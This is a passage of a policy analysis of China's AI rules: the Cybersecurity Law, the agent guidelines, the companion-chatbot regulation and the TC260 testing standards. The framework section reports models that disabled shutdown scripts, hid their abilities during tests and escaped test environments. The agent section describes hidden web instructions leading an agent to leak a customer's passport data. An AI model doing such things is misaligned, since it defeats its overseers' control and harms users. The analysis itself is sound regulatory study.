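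Developers' duties come from older parts of the law, which apply to them because they run online services. They must protect their networks, keep logs for at least six months and have a plan for security incidents. If they discover a security defect, vulnerability "or other risks" in a product, they must fix it at once, tell users and report it to regulators. A regulator might use those words against a developer whose agent ignored an order to stop. But the duty starts only when the company discovers the problem, so a company that tests less will have fewer problems it must fix and report.

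For failures to protect a network or prepare for incidents, the scale for an ordinary operator is as follows, in the translation from CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026):

| Situation | Fine on the company (yuan) | Fine on the staff responsible (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| First finding, no harm | Warning; optional fine of 10,000–50,000 | None |
| Refusal to correct, or harm to cybersecurity | 50,000–500,000 | 10,000–100,000 |
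| Severe consequences, such as a large data leak | 500,000–2 million | 50,000–200,000 |
| Exceptionally severe consequences, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions | 2 million–10 million | 200,000–1 million |

Legislators raised the maximum penalties after some Standing Committee members, government departments and members of the public asked for heavier ones, according to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*. DLA Piper's *China amendments to cybersecurity law effective 1 January 2026* (2025) gives the new maximum for companies that do not operate critical infrastructure as 2 million yuan, up from 100,000. The wording does not clearly exclude these companies from the 10 million yuan band, but its only example concerns critical infrastructure.

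Even a fine of 10 million yuan, about $1.5 million, is small for a large developer. Zhipu's adjusted loss averaged more than that per day in the first half of 2026. Managers may worry more about the personal fines, which can reach 1 million yuan.

Regulators can also act before any harm occurs. Under Article 58, provincial or national departments that find a "relatively significant" security risk can call in a company's legal representative or head, and the company must then make the changes they ask for. This is the legal basis for a regulatory summons (yuetan, 约谈) over network security. Regulators can close a company's app or revoke its operating licence only for some violations, such as letting people publish or send messages without checking their identity. The article on network protection provides for warnings, orders and fines.

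Article 69 separately penalises operators that fail to stop or delete forbidden content, starting with a warning and public criticism. Articles 61 to 69 do not make it an offence to fail to test what an AI model can do. To punish inadequate testing under these articles, a regulator would have to link it to something else, such as a data leak or forbidden content left online.

### The 2026 guidelines on agents

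The May 2026 opinions on AI agents do not bind companies, but they address the problem of control more directly than the Interim Measures do. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, they divide an agent's decisions into those only the user may make, those that need the user's permission, and those the agent may make alone. The opinions do not assign particular actions to these groups, so developers must decide where making a payment or deleting a file belongs. The opinions also call for built-in limits on agents' behaviour and, in important uses, records that let people trace what an agent did.

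Supervision of an agent would depend on where people use it and how much harm it could do. In sensitive sectors, the CAC and the sector's regulator would decide which uses to allow, and could require filing, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, the opinions rely mainly on companies' own assessments and on rules set by platforms and industry bodies. An office assistant could therefore receive lighter supervision even if it ran on one of the country's most capable models, unless officials gave more weight to its potential impact.

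The opinions' section on industry self-regulation proposes credit ratings for companies that work on agents, with discipline for those that conceal information about defects. Participation would be voluntary, so a company concealing defects could stay out. The opinions also support mandatory standards for agents in health care, transport, media and public security, which would bind companies if the government adopted them.

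In an interview on the day the opinions were published, a CAC official named "behavioral loss-of-control" among the risks of agents, according to the translation in Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). The official also cited the State Council's target of more than 70% adoption of agents and similar products by 2027. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) likewise presents the opinions as a way to foster the industry's orderly growth. Officials who have to meet an adoption target will find it hard to delay popular products for more tests.

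MIIT followed on 6 November with a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices with preinstalled agents. Xinhua's *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) reports that the notice calls for risk assessments and better testing as part of network-access management, the system under which MIIT approves devices that connect to the telecoms network. Before a company updates the agent on devices already in use, it must prepare a plan, have experts assess it and seek opinions. A notice ranks below a departmental rule, but MIIT can put pressure on manufacturers through the approval they need, so the notice could have more practical effect than the May opinions, although only on preinstalled agents.

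### What the rules leave out

None of the texts described above applies to a company simply because it is training a model of a certain size or ability. The Interim Measures regulate training data, but only for companies that offer a service to the mainland public. Some research projects must undergo ethics reviews, but a developer can otherwise finish training a powerful model before it has to show the CAC anything.

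The same exemption covers internal use. The CAC's Chinese text of the *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023) excludes organisations that develop or apply (研发、应用) the technology without providing it to the public. Han Kun's *平衡与发展* (2023) welcomed this because it made research cheaper and reassured companies that wanted to use AI in their own work. The exemption also lets a developer use an unreleased model for months to write code or run experiments without filing it. The developer must still protect its network and handle personal data lawfully, and nobody may use the model to break into other people's computers. Those duties do not include checking whether the model would evade its operators.

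It is less clear whether the measures cover publishing open weights. They govern services that generate content, and a developer that only uploads a model for others to run may not be providing one. The leading Chinese developers usually also run a public chatbot on their models, and the filing requirement applies to that chatbot. But the measures don't clearly require a developer to complete the filing before it publishes the weights.

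The binding texts also contain no general duty to assess catastrophic risk. A developer does not have to find out before release whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, or whether it could escape human control. The rules also don't require operators to limit an agent's computing power, spending or permissions, and limits on spending or permissions can make an agent less useful to paying customers. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts consider fears about runaway agents overstated, because people can set such limits or shut an agent down. That argument is reasonable for agents whose operators do set limits.

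The 2026 texts narrow these gaps only a little. MIIT's notice introduces risk assessment for devices with built-in agents, and the May opinions mention loss of control but do not require anyone to test for it. Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law could be more useful to regulators than it first appears, because the CAC might argue that its wording on risk assessment and supervision provides the basis in higher law needed to impose further duties on companies. The CAC has not yet used the article to require assessments of frontier models.

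A national AI law would be a firmer basis for these rules. The State Council's 2026 legislative plan called for faster work on AI legislation, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. The NDRC said in July that it would speed up the AI law, according to Merits & Tree. The government has given no date for passing it.

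## How safety duties changed between draft and final rule

China has no AI law, so the CAC adds duties by issuing rules, often after publishing a draft for comment. Comparing the draft with the final text shows which duties officials added, weakened or deleted. Asking who gained from each change then shows how officials traded safety against business. The comparison cannot show who asked for a change, and a deletion that saves companies money may also remove a duty that nobody could have carried out.

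The fullest example is the regulation on AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend, partner or relative. The CAC published a draft on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026. It issued the final version with the NDRC, MIIT, the police ministry and the market regulator on 10 April, and the regulation took effect on 15 July.

### What the companion regulation requires

The regulation covers services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of talking, and that offer continuous emotional interaction to the public in mainland China. *Love, Simulated* (Roeingh, 2026) estimates the Chinese market at about 50 billion yuan in 2025, with users aged 18 to 24 making up around 65%. *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (Just Security, 2026) cites a survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20% tended to depend on AI instead of thinking for themselves,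 and a similar share preferred chatting with AI to talking to people.

Providers must tell users that they are talking to an AI. They must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use and show a prominent warning if they notice signs of dependence. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. If a user shows extreme emotion, the chatbot must respond with calming words and encourage them to seek help. If a user clearly signals suicide, self-harm or a major financial loss, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

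Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other companion service. Providers must also take effective steps to identify minors and switch them to a restricted mode.

A provider must send a safety assessment to the provincial CAC office when it launches a companion service, when new technology significantly changes the service, and when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Officials review the reports every year and can inspect a company on site. App stores must check that a companion app's assessment and filing are complete. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that these duties add to the existing duties on generative AI, so a companion app still needs its other filings.

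### What changed after the consultation

The main differences between the draft and the final regulation, using City-Yuwa's full translation of the latter, are as follows:

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final, April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Services that imitate people and interact emotionally | Only continuous emotional interaction; work assistants, study tools and similar services without it are exempt | Looser |
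| User in crisis | A human takes over the conversation | The provider offers help and alerts a contact | Looser |
| Training on users' chats | Separate consent for all chat data | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information | Looser |
| Older users | No imitation of their relatives | Guidance and risk warnings | Looser |
| Major safety risks | Restrict service, keep records, report to authorities | Restrict service, keep records | Looser |
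| Minors | Guardian's consent for emotional companionship | No virtual partners or relatives; parental consent for other services under 14 | Mostly stricter |
| Leaving a chat | Easy exit from "emotional companionship" services | Easy exit from every covered service | Stricter |
| Penalties | Warnings, orders, suspension | The same, plus fines of up to 200,000 yuan | Stricter |

Companies objected most to the rule on training data. Existing standards let them train on users' conversations by default as long as people could opt out within four clicks. The draft would have required them to ask each user first. In a commentary translated in ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, Chen He, a data compliance manager at a large securities firm, predicted that AI companies would "collectively raise concerns". Chen asked readers whether they would agree to such a request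 from ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* argued that the data would become almost impossible to obtain. According to ChinAI, an analyst at a large Chinese technology company writes that blog, so its view probably reflects the industry's thinking.

The final regulation requires separate consent only for sensitive personal information. Lawyers disagree about how much of a concession this is. Latham & Watkins follow the narrow wording. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, treats separate consent as the rule for companion training data generally and warns that opt-out systems may need changing. The text favours the narrow reading. But people tell AI companions about their health and other private matters, so a company that doesn't want to ask for consent will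 have to find and filter out those passages.

There were better safety reasons for dropping the human takeover. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026), written before the final text appeared, called the requirement logistically complicated and cited the legal scholar Jeremy Daum, who pointed out that a stranger suddenly entering a conversation the user thought was private could make a crisis worse. The replacement is also cheaper, because a company can automate much of its response and does not need staff ready to take over chats. Officials did strengthen a related duty. The draft required emergency contacts at registration only for minors and older people, but under the final version, providers are to ask users generally for their age and a guardian or emergency contact.

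Narrowing the scope mattered most to the makers of general chatbots, since almost any chatbot can sound sympathetic when a user is upset. Singer and Sheehan doubted that the CAC would impose such strict duties on all general chatbots, because doing so would probably hurt Chinese competitiveness. The final text still does not define when emotional interaction becomes "continuous". Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who sits on TC260, had proposed a test for emotional interaction that would bring a conversation under the regulation if it met any two of three criteria: the system actively reads the user's emotions, that reading changes its answers, and it has a "structured empathetic style". TC260 had called for submissions for a companion standard while the draft was still being revised.

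The regulation still burdened companies after officials softened it, and the largest platforms responded by removing features. Tencent's Yuanbao closed its companion feature on 30 June, and Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao withdrew their user-made characters around 15 July. Doubao alone had about 345 million monthly users. All three kept their general assistants, their main products, because the regulation exempted ordinary assistants. Smaller companion apps kept running, and ByteDance sent users who wanted companions to Maoxiang, another of its apps, whose privacy policy said only that it "may" verify a user's age.

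*China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, concludes that the final regulation is softer than the draft overall but stricter on children. The ban on virtual partners for minors supports the conclusion about children, but the rest of the section on minors is more mixed. The draft required a guardian's consent before anyone under 18 used an emotional companion, while the final text requires it only for children under 14. A 16-year-old can therefore use companion services other than virtual partners without a parent's permission. The final text also drops parents' right to have a child's chat history deleted. Geopolitechs had criticised that right, asking what a provider should do if a parent wanted the records deleted and a 15-year-old objected.

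The draft banned services that imitate an older user's relatives, but the final rule allows them and still lists companionship for older people as a use to encourage. The market is large, since China has 323 million people aged 60 or over and more than half of them live apart from their children. Roeingh describes an 84-year-old woman in Hubei who fell in love with an AI character, talked to it for ten hours a day and spent a lot of money on it. The final rule would require her provider to guide and warn her, but would also allow it to offer her an imitation of a relative, such as her son.

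### Designing for dependence

The draft barred providers from making it a "design goal" to replace social life, control users' minds or induce addiction. The final version changed this to "service goal". Officials also removed design from the stages at which providers must set safety requirements, so the duties now begin at deployment.

The new wording may help regulators by covering decisions made after launch, such as sending lonely users more messages. Under the draft, a company could have said that such decisions were not part of the design. But both versions require an inspector to work out what the company intended, which is difficult because few product plans will list addiction as a goal.

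Article 8 of the final text deals with this partly by banning conduct. A service may not cater excessively to users, induce emotional dependence or addiction, and damage their real relationships. Roeingh considers this unusual because it targets a pattern of behaviour by the system, such as constant flattery, rather than any particular harmful sentence. Just Security treats dependence and damaged relationships as alternatives, but the grammar lets a company argue that a regulator must prove both, and evidence about a user's friendships will be hard to get.

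Officials weakened the duty to look for dependence. The draft required providers to be able to assess how dependent each user was. The final rule still requires them to be able to warn about excessive dependence, but they must show a warning only when they "discover" the problem, so a company that looks less closely will have to show fewer warnings. The draft also required the safety assessment to cover compliance with almost all operating duties, including those on dependence. The final list of assessment topics includes users' ages and hours of use but, as Just Security notes, not dependence itself.

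The special protections are based on age. 董慧娟 and 汪彬 (2026) criticise this in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* and want regulators to consider users' mental state as well. A depressed 30-year-old gets the general protections, including the two-hour reminders and help in a crisis, but none designed for people especially likely to become dependent.

The draft also said that the state would prevent "abuse and loss of control" (滥用失控), but the final text omits the phrase. The deletion is poor evidence that officials had stopped caring about the problem, because the phrase was a statement of principle with little practical force, and just a month later the CAC named loss of control as a risk of AI agents.

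### Other drafts, other directions

Officials had softened the 2023 generative AI rules in much the same way. The April 2023 draft required developers to ensure that their training data were true, accurate, objective and diverse. The final measures, issued three months later, require only "effective measures" to improve those qualities. No developer could have guaranteed the truth of billions of web pages, so the original duty would have put every company in violation and let officials choose whom to punish. But the change also removed a clear obligation without adding a measurable one. Officials also deleted the draft's fines and its power to end a service permanently, as PwC pointed out at the time. They did, however, add fines to the companion regulation.

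The technical standards also changed between drafts. An early version of the basic safety requirements for generative AI required developers to keep a blacklist of data sources and not to train on anything from them. ChinAI reports that later drafts dropped the blacklist. Such a list is not hard to keep, but it would have left developers with less training data when good data was already scarce.

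A related standard covers the examples that people write or label to teach a model how to behave. AI Safety in China (2025) found that the draft required 30% of these examples to be about safety, and that the final version cut the share to 3% but added a minimum of 200 examples for each risk. The minimum makes sense because a developer could otherwise meet the percentage with examples about one easy subject, but it doesn't explain why the overall share had to fall by nine-tenths.

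The most important deletion for frontier models came before TC260 published the draft national standard. A preparatory document for the basic requirements had mentioned models that deceive people, copy themselves, or can help make malware and biological or chemical weapons. The draft left this out, as did the final version in April 2025. Deleting the mention would have saved companies little, but it removed the possibility that it would grow into a duty to test. The drafters may also have decided that nobody yet had reliable tests for these dangers.

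The ethics review measures of April 2026 became stricter between the draft and the final version. MIIT and nine other bodies issued them for universities, research institutes and companies whose AI work may raise ethical risks. An ethics committee must review such projects before they go ahead. The draft asked organisations to set up committees "where conditions permit", but the final version deletes that phrase, according to AI Safety in China. A company can no longer cite a lack of staff or money as an excuse, though it can pay an outside service centre to do the review.

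Committees look at whether a project is fair, controllable and explainable, and at its effects on human welfare and privacy, among other things. Three kinds of work also need a second review by outside experts:

- systems that join people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and applications able to mobilise public opinion or shape social attitudes;
- highly autonomous decision systems used where people could get hurt.

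This review is one of the few safety checks that can start while a model is still in development. It is also easy to weaken. A large company that wants to launch a product has its own committee of employees do the first review. Projects can skip the second review, by outside experts, if they already go through a filing or approval that makes ethics a condition. 段 and colleagues present this exemption as relief for companies, and suggest that a companion app might qualify through its safety assessment and algorithm filing. If the CAC treats those filings as covering ethics, many of the services most likely to influence people could avoid the expert review.

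Officials did add one protection against conflicts of interest by barring a service centre from doing both reviews of the same project. CAICT, MIIT's own research body, is considering opening such a centre, which would give it a say over companies that the ministry is trying to promote.

### The AI law that nobody has passed

Chinese scholars have written three well-known drafts of a general AI law, none of which has official status. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) confirms this for the first, which came from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS). A group led by Zhang Linghan at the China University of Political Science and Law wrote the second, and scholars at Nanjing University released the third in April 2026.

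The CASS draft would require licences for high-risk uses of AI. According to another issue of AI Safety in China (2025), its third version added protection for whistleblowers. Employees could report serious dangers or legal violations, including deliberate distortion of safety assessment results, and their employers could not retaliate. Government departments would have to open their own channels for these reports. This would help expose companies that run too few tests, which is the shortcut inspectors find hardest to see, because the people who know about it usually work there.

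The Nanjing draft is 13 pages long, compared with about 30 for each of the others, and leaves most details to later rules. It bans some uses, such as manipulating minors and large-scale unlawful surveillance, and has a second tier for high-risk activities. That tier includes AI in health care, courts, hiring and critical infrastructure, as well as systems whose capacity to spread content, make automated decisions or mobilise people could cause "systemic risk". This last category might include a general-purpose frontier model, but the draft classifies systems mostly by what people use them for.

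The government now treats a comprehensive AI law as less urgent. The State Council's plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law for submission to the legislature, but its 2025 plan mentioned only "advancing legislative work" on AI's healthy development. Zhang defended the change, arguing that AI affects so many existing laws that legislators should update those, for example by covering assisted driving in the road traffic law, and add small, targeted rules before attempting a comprehensive law. Two articles in state media in April 2026 went further, calling conditions for a unified law "not ripe" and a systematic law too rigid for a fast-moving technology.

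The State Council and the NDRC nevertheless called for faster work on the law in 2026. Neither call was itself a bill, and AI Safety in China was still covering "expert draft AI Laws" in October.

The argument that a law would be too rigid is reasonable for technical details, which standards can handle, but weaker for basic powers. A short law could let regulators demand evaluations before release, protect whistleblowers and set serious fines, while leaving the choice of tests to others. Delaying the law mostly benefits developers of frontier models, since the CAC cannot impose heavy new duties on them by itself.

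### Industry pressure or lessons learned?

Officials may have changed the draft because companies persuaded them to weaken it, or because they learned from the consultation which duties would work. Removing expensive duties that companies could have carried out would suggest lobbying. Learning is the more likely explanation if officials mainly fixed duties that were impractical or harmful, and sometimes added new ones.

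The human takeover and the 2023 demand for true data fit the second account. Both were unrealistic as written, and Daum objected to the takeover on grounds of user safety. The clearer rules on leaving a chat, the wider collection of emergency contacts and the new fines also suggest that officials were trying to improve the regulation, since companies had little reason to ask for them.

Learning explains the other deletions less well. A company can easily ask users for consent before training on their chats, but many users would refuse. It can also stop offering imitations of an older person's relatives, since the same regulation requires it to do so for minors. Officials also deleted the duty to report serious dangers to the authorities, though reporting a danger takes little effort compared with dealing with it. The Cybersecurity Law still requires companies to report security defects in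 their products. Each of these duties was workable, and each change spared companies lost revenue, lost data or unwelcome attention.

Companies do resist the government. ChinAI cites Financial Times reporting that Alibaba and Tencent refused to hand over customers' loan data for a national credit-scoring scheme. But officials may not have needed much persuading to ease the rules on companion AI. The State Council had already called for its faster development, and the NDRC and MIIT, which both have an interest in growth, co-signed the final regulation after the CAC had issued the draft alone. Singer and Sheehan thought CAC officials presumably knew how badly the consent rule could hurt Chinese AI companies. If so, they may have weakened it before any company complained.

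Both explanations are probably right for different duties, but industry interests best explain the change to the training-data rule, whether companies pressed those interests or officials shared them. Officials were firmest about children, whose protection has strong public support and who are a smaller part of the market than young adults. They were more flexible about data that companies need to improve their models. A future duty to test frontier models before release would also be costly, so it would likely meet the same resistance, without the public support that helped the rules on children.

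## What the technical standards measure

The binding rules require a developer to test its chatbot but don't specify how much testing is enough. Most of the numbers are in technical standards from TC260. The main one, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and deals mostly with what a model writes. TC260 discusses loss of control, cyberattacks and agents in a separate advisory document, the AI Safety Governance Framework.

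### The basic standard for generative AI

TC260 developed the standard from TC260-003, a technical document it had published in February 2024. Of the 41 organisations that drafted the standard, 23 are companies, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax. These companies know which tests are practical, but they also have an interest in pass marks that their own models can reach.

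The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- violations of "core socialist values", such as subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity and harmful false information (8 risks);
- discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, sex, age or health (9);
- commercial violations, such as infringing copyright or leaking trade secrets (5);
- violations of other people's rights, including harm to their health, reputation or privacy (7);
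- wrong or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine, finance and psychological counselling (2).

Most of the 31 risks listed in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a standard from China's State Administration for Market Regulation, concern unlawful or offensive content. The list doesn't name cyberattacks, weapons, deception by the model or loss of control, although a regulator might fit help with a cyberattack under the general items on national security or illegal content. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, nevertheless translated *anquan* as "safety" in its English version, reasoning that the standard is mainly about preventing accidents and unforeseen problems.

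Testing begins with the training data. A company must sample each source, such as a website or an open dataset, before collecting from it and again afterwards. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful, the company may not use that source. It must then filter all the remaining data. Data labelers must pass an exam, and nobody may both label and check the same task. A human reviewer must approve every example that teaches the model to answer safely, so this review is one of the more expensive duties to carry out properly.

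The company also writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk and 20 on each of the others. It needs two more banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. It must update all three at least once a month. The recommended checks are as follows:

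| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Model's answers, by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Model's answers, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
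| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

Under the requirement in the last row, a company cannot pass with a chatbot that refuses all sensitive questions. The questions the chatbot should answer include some about China's political system, history and national heroes, so it must give acceptable answers on these subjects.

The 90% requirement applies to the model's direct output, before any filtering. Users of a finished service should see fewer bad answers, because the provider must also screen what they type with keywords or other software. People who download an open-weight model and run it themselves don't get the provider's filters.

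Only some of these figures are formal requirements of the standard. The 90% pass rate and the 5% limit on bad data are in its main text. The sample sizes, question bank sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix of reference methods. A company could test only 200 questions and argue that it had met the main requirement. The officials who review its filing might reject that argument, since the main text refers to the appendix for the test method.

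A company can also follow the appendix closely and still test very little, because it writes its own questions and its own criteria for a bad answer, and the standard sets no level of difficulty. If its staff write 2,000 easy questions, an unsafe model can pass.

### What a 90% pass rate allows

This part uses simple statistics to show how much a pass proves. The calculations are the author's, not the standard's.

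Suppose that a model gives unacceptable answers to 8% of the questions that people might put to it on these subjects. A tester draws 1,000 questions at random, and the model passes if at least 900 answers are acceptable, so it can fail up to 100 times. On average it will fail 80 times, with a standard deviation of about 8.6. The limit is therefore more than two standard deviations above the average. If each answer is independent of the others, the exact chance of passing is

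P(X ≤ 100) = Σ C(1000, k) × 0.08^k × 0.92^(1000−k), summed from k = 0 to k = 100,

where X is the number of failures. This comes to about 99%. The same formula gives the chances for other models:

| True failure rate | Average failures in 1,000 answers | Chance of passing one test |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 80 | 99% |
| 9% | 90 | 88% |
| 10% | 100 | 53% |
| 11% | 110 | 17% |
| 12% | 120 | 3% |

The test is reasonably good at distinguishing a model that fails 8% of the time from one that fails 12% of the time. A company following the appendix has to pass both the human and the software check, so a borderline model is less likely to pass by luck. But the standard doesn't limit how many times a company may draw new questions and try again, or require companies to report failed attempts. A model with an 11% failure rate has about an even chance of passing a given check within four tries.

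The pass mark also applies to the average score across all risks. A company has to include only 20 questions on harm to people's physical or mental health, which is 1% of a 2,000-question bank. The model could answer all 20 badly and lose about one percentage point from its score.

A perfect score does not rule out rare failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting no failures in 1,000 independent tests is (1 − p)^1000, which is still about 5% when p is 0.3%. A tester who sees no failures can therefore be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce about 3,000 bad answers.

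That may be tolerable for an insulting joke, but not for instructions that helped someone make a biological weapon. If a model gave such help once in every 10,000 dangerous requests, a test with 1,000 of those requests would miss the problem about 90% of the time. A tester would need about 30,000 requests without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 10,000. The standard's random sample of questions is a poor way to find such weaknesses. Specialists can do better by deliberately searching for them.

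Sampling the training data has the same weakness. A check of 4,000 items can estimate the overall share of bad material even in a huge collection. But if an attacker hid 500 poisoned documents among a billion, the sample would have about a 1 in 500 chance of including any of them. The software check would cover far more of the data, but might not recognise poisoned documents written to look harmless. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, acknowledged part of this problem in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the national radio broadcaster's website. He said that China still needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails.

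These calculations also assume that the model hasn't seen the questions before. The standard encourages developers to build a bank of questions that provoke bad answers, train the model to handle them better, and then test it again. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but the standard doesn't require them to keep the training questions separate from those used in the final assessment. A model could score almost 100% on familiar questions and still fail 20% of new ones. Monthly updates to the questions help only a little, because the standard doesn't specify how many must change.

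A company under pressure to launch could save weeks of work by reusing its questions. The main check on this is the provincial CAC office's own questioning during filing.

### The Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026

TC260 has published a new version of its AI safety framework every September since 2024, during National Cybersecurity Week. The first, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), was meant to put China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative into practice. Geopolitechs's *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares that version to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual. Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that research institutes and companies helped write it under the CAC's guidance.

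The framework covered loss of control from the start, though at first only as a remote possibility. According to Geopolitechs, version 1.0 included an extreme scenario in which AI became self-aware and escaped human control. AI Safety in China nevertheless credited that version with "substantial treatment" of frontier risks. Version 2.0 kept the self-awareness scenario and added practical measures, such as a kill switch and a way to restore an earlier version of a model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described version 2.0 as a comprehensive account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks.

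TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes preventing loss of control in one of its five governing principles. It describes the problem as one that has already begun, citing industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, hid their abilities when they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. The framework also calls for monitoring for AI that speeds up its own improvement beyond what humans can predict or control, and for research into shared guidelines on catastrophic risks.

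TC260's experts write that a model can behave differently when it recognises a test, and that this calls the validity of safety testing into question. The basic standard doesn't require companies to check for this. A larger question bank won't help much if a model behaves well only during tests.

The framework has also become more specific about misuse. Geopolitechs found that the first two versions covered deepfake scams and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.0 has a separate category for cybersecurity. According to TC260, attackers can now carry out complex operations by giving an AI instructions in ordinary language, and defences based on fixed rules may fail. Version 3.0 also covers attacks that nobody ordered, in which an agent with a legitimate task decides that breaking into another system is the best way to finish it.

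Geopolitechs lists lightweight open-source models among the developments that led to version 2.0, because they made advanced AI easier to obtain. According to version 3.0, users can remove or weaken an open model's safety mechanisms, and the developer cannot repair every copy after release. The drafters also criticise closed models, whose makers set the safety rules alone and give outsiders little chance to audit them. Chinese developers similarly argue that openness lets cybersecurity teams inspect and adapt models for defence, according to The Straits Times. That benefit doesn't remove the need to test a model for dangerous abilities before publishing its weights.

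Developers now have more to do under the framework. By Geopolitechs' count, Version 2.0 contained more than 30 measures for the stages of an AI system's life, including keeping logs and checking outside tools for vulnerabilities. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, notes in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that this version also introduced principles for grading risks. Version 3.0 has separate guidelines for people who develop models, build applications, operate them and use them. 央广网 reports that companies are to make safety part of every stage from design to withdrawal.

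Version 3.0 grades a system's risk by where people use it, how many use it and how capable it is. None of the binding rules on chatbots gives developers extra duties because a model is more capable. A regulator that adopted this grading could require more from developers of frontier models.

The framework also reflects the conflict between safety and growth. It commits to giving development and *anquan* equal weight, but in the same paragraph it calls AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). It favours regulatory sandboxes, supervised trials in which companies can test new products and correct mistakes. Depending on the conditions regulators set for each trial, a sandbox can reveal problems before a full launch or allow a company to put off expensive safety work.

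The drafters list export controls by "individual countries", an apparent reference to the United States, among the risks to AI's supply chain, so *anquan* as they use it also covers access to foreign chips.

### Agents

Agents, once marginal to the framework, are now central to it. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed by state television and quoted in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), said that since late 2025 models had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. An agent's online actions can now have physical effects.

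Version 3.0 divides the risks of agents into four kinds:

- An agent may have too much authority, or someone may steal or imitate its identity.
- It may misunderstand its task, or an attacker may give it a different goal.
- The tools it uses may contain faults or malicious instructions.
- Its memory may keep private data or false information that affects later decisions.

If an agent that books travel for a customer reads a web page with hidden instructions, it might send the customer's passport details to a stranger. The 90% test would not detect this because it measures only the agent's written answers, which could look acceptable throughout. GB/T 45654-2025 does require providers to watch for malicious inputs, including attacks of this type, but a useful test for agents would also have to measure how often they exceed their permissions and whether they stop when told to.

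TC260's version 3.0 has a nine-page appendix on agents, with its own framework for managing their risks. In January 2026, TC260 sought comments on its draft guide to the security of AI applications. Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and ByteDance's cloud business helped write the guide, along with banks and government information centres for health, education and transport. In June, TC260 ordered work on three new recommended cybersecurity standards. The market regulator held a press conference that month on standards for connecting agents to one another, according to Merits & Tree. Connection standards will help companies sell agents that work together, but they won't necessarily make the agents safer.

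### Emergencies and outside assessors

The basic standard also requires companies to monitor their models continuously after launch, have emergency measures ready and deal promptly with problems they find. AI Safety in China reported that TC260 added guidance on emergency response for AI in 2025. The Cybersecurity Law already required companies to have a plan for security incidents, so a regulator can punish a company that has no plan, but would have a weaker case against one that has a plan and departs from TC260's guidance.

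The standard's test methods are meant for providers, regulators and independent evaluators, but it doesn't require companies to hire outside assessors. After an important update, the company organises the new assessment itself. The standard doesn't define an important update, so a company in a hurry to release a model might call a major change minor and skip the assessment.

Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the bodies that worked on version 3.0, described a stronger system to 央广网 and presented it as already built. In Li's account, the system combines companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators, and testers change the questions as the technology changes. Li gave no figures for how many companies have faced an outside check or failed one. Wang's remarks in the same report suggest that important parts of the testing are still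 missing.

An outside assessor could solve some of the problems with the 90% test by writing new questions and keeping them secret. But if the company chooses and pays the assessor, the assessor has a reason to please it. Spot checks by regulators would reduce this conflict of interest, especially if officials repeated some of the assessor's tests and compared the results. These checks would cost the state money and need specialists whom the CAC may not have.

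### What a regulator can enforce

Regulators have the most power to enforce the basic standard when a company files a service. GB/T 45654-2025 is intended partly to support filing, and officials can delay an application if the company's tests fall short. Although the standard is only recommended, it can therefore work much like a binding rule for a developer that wants to launch a chatbot in mainland China.

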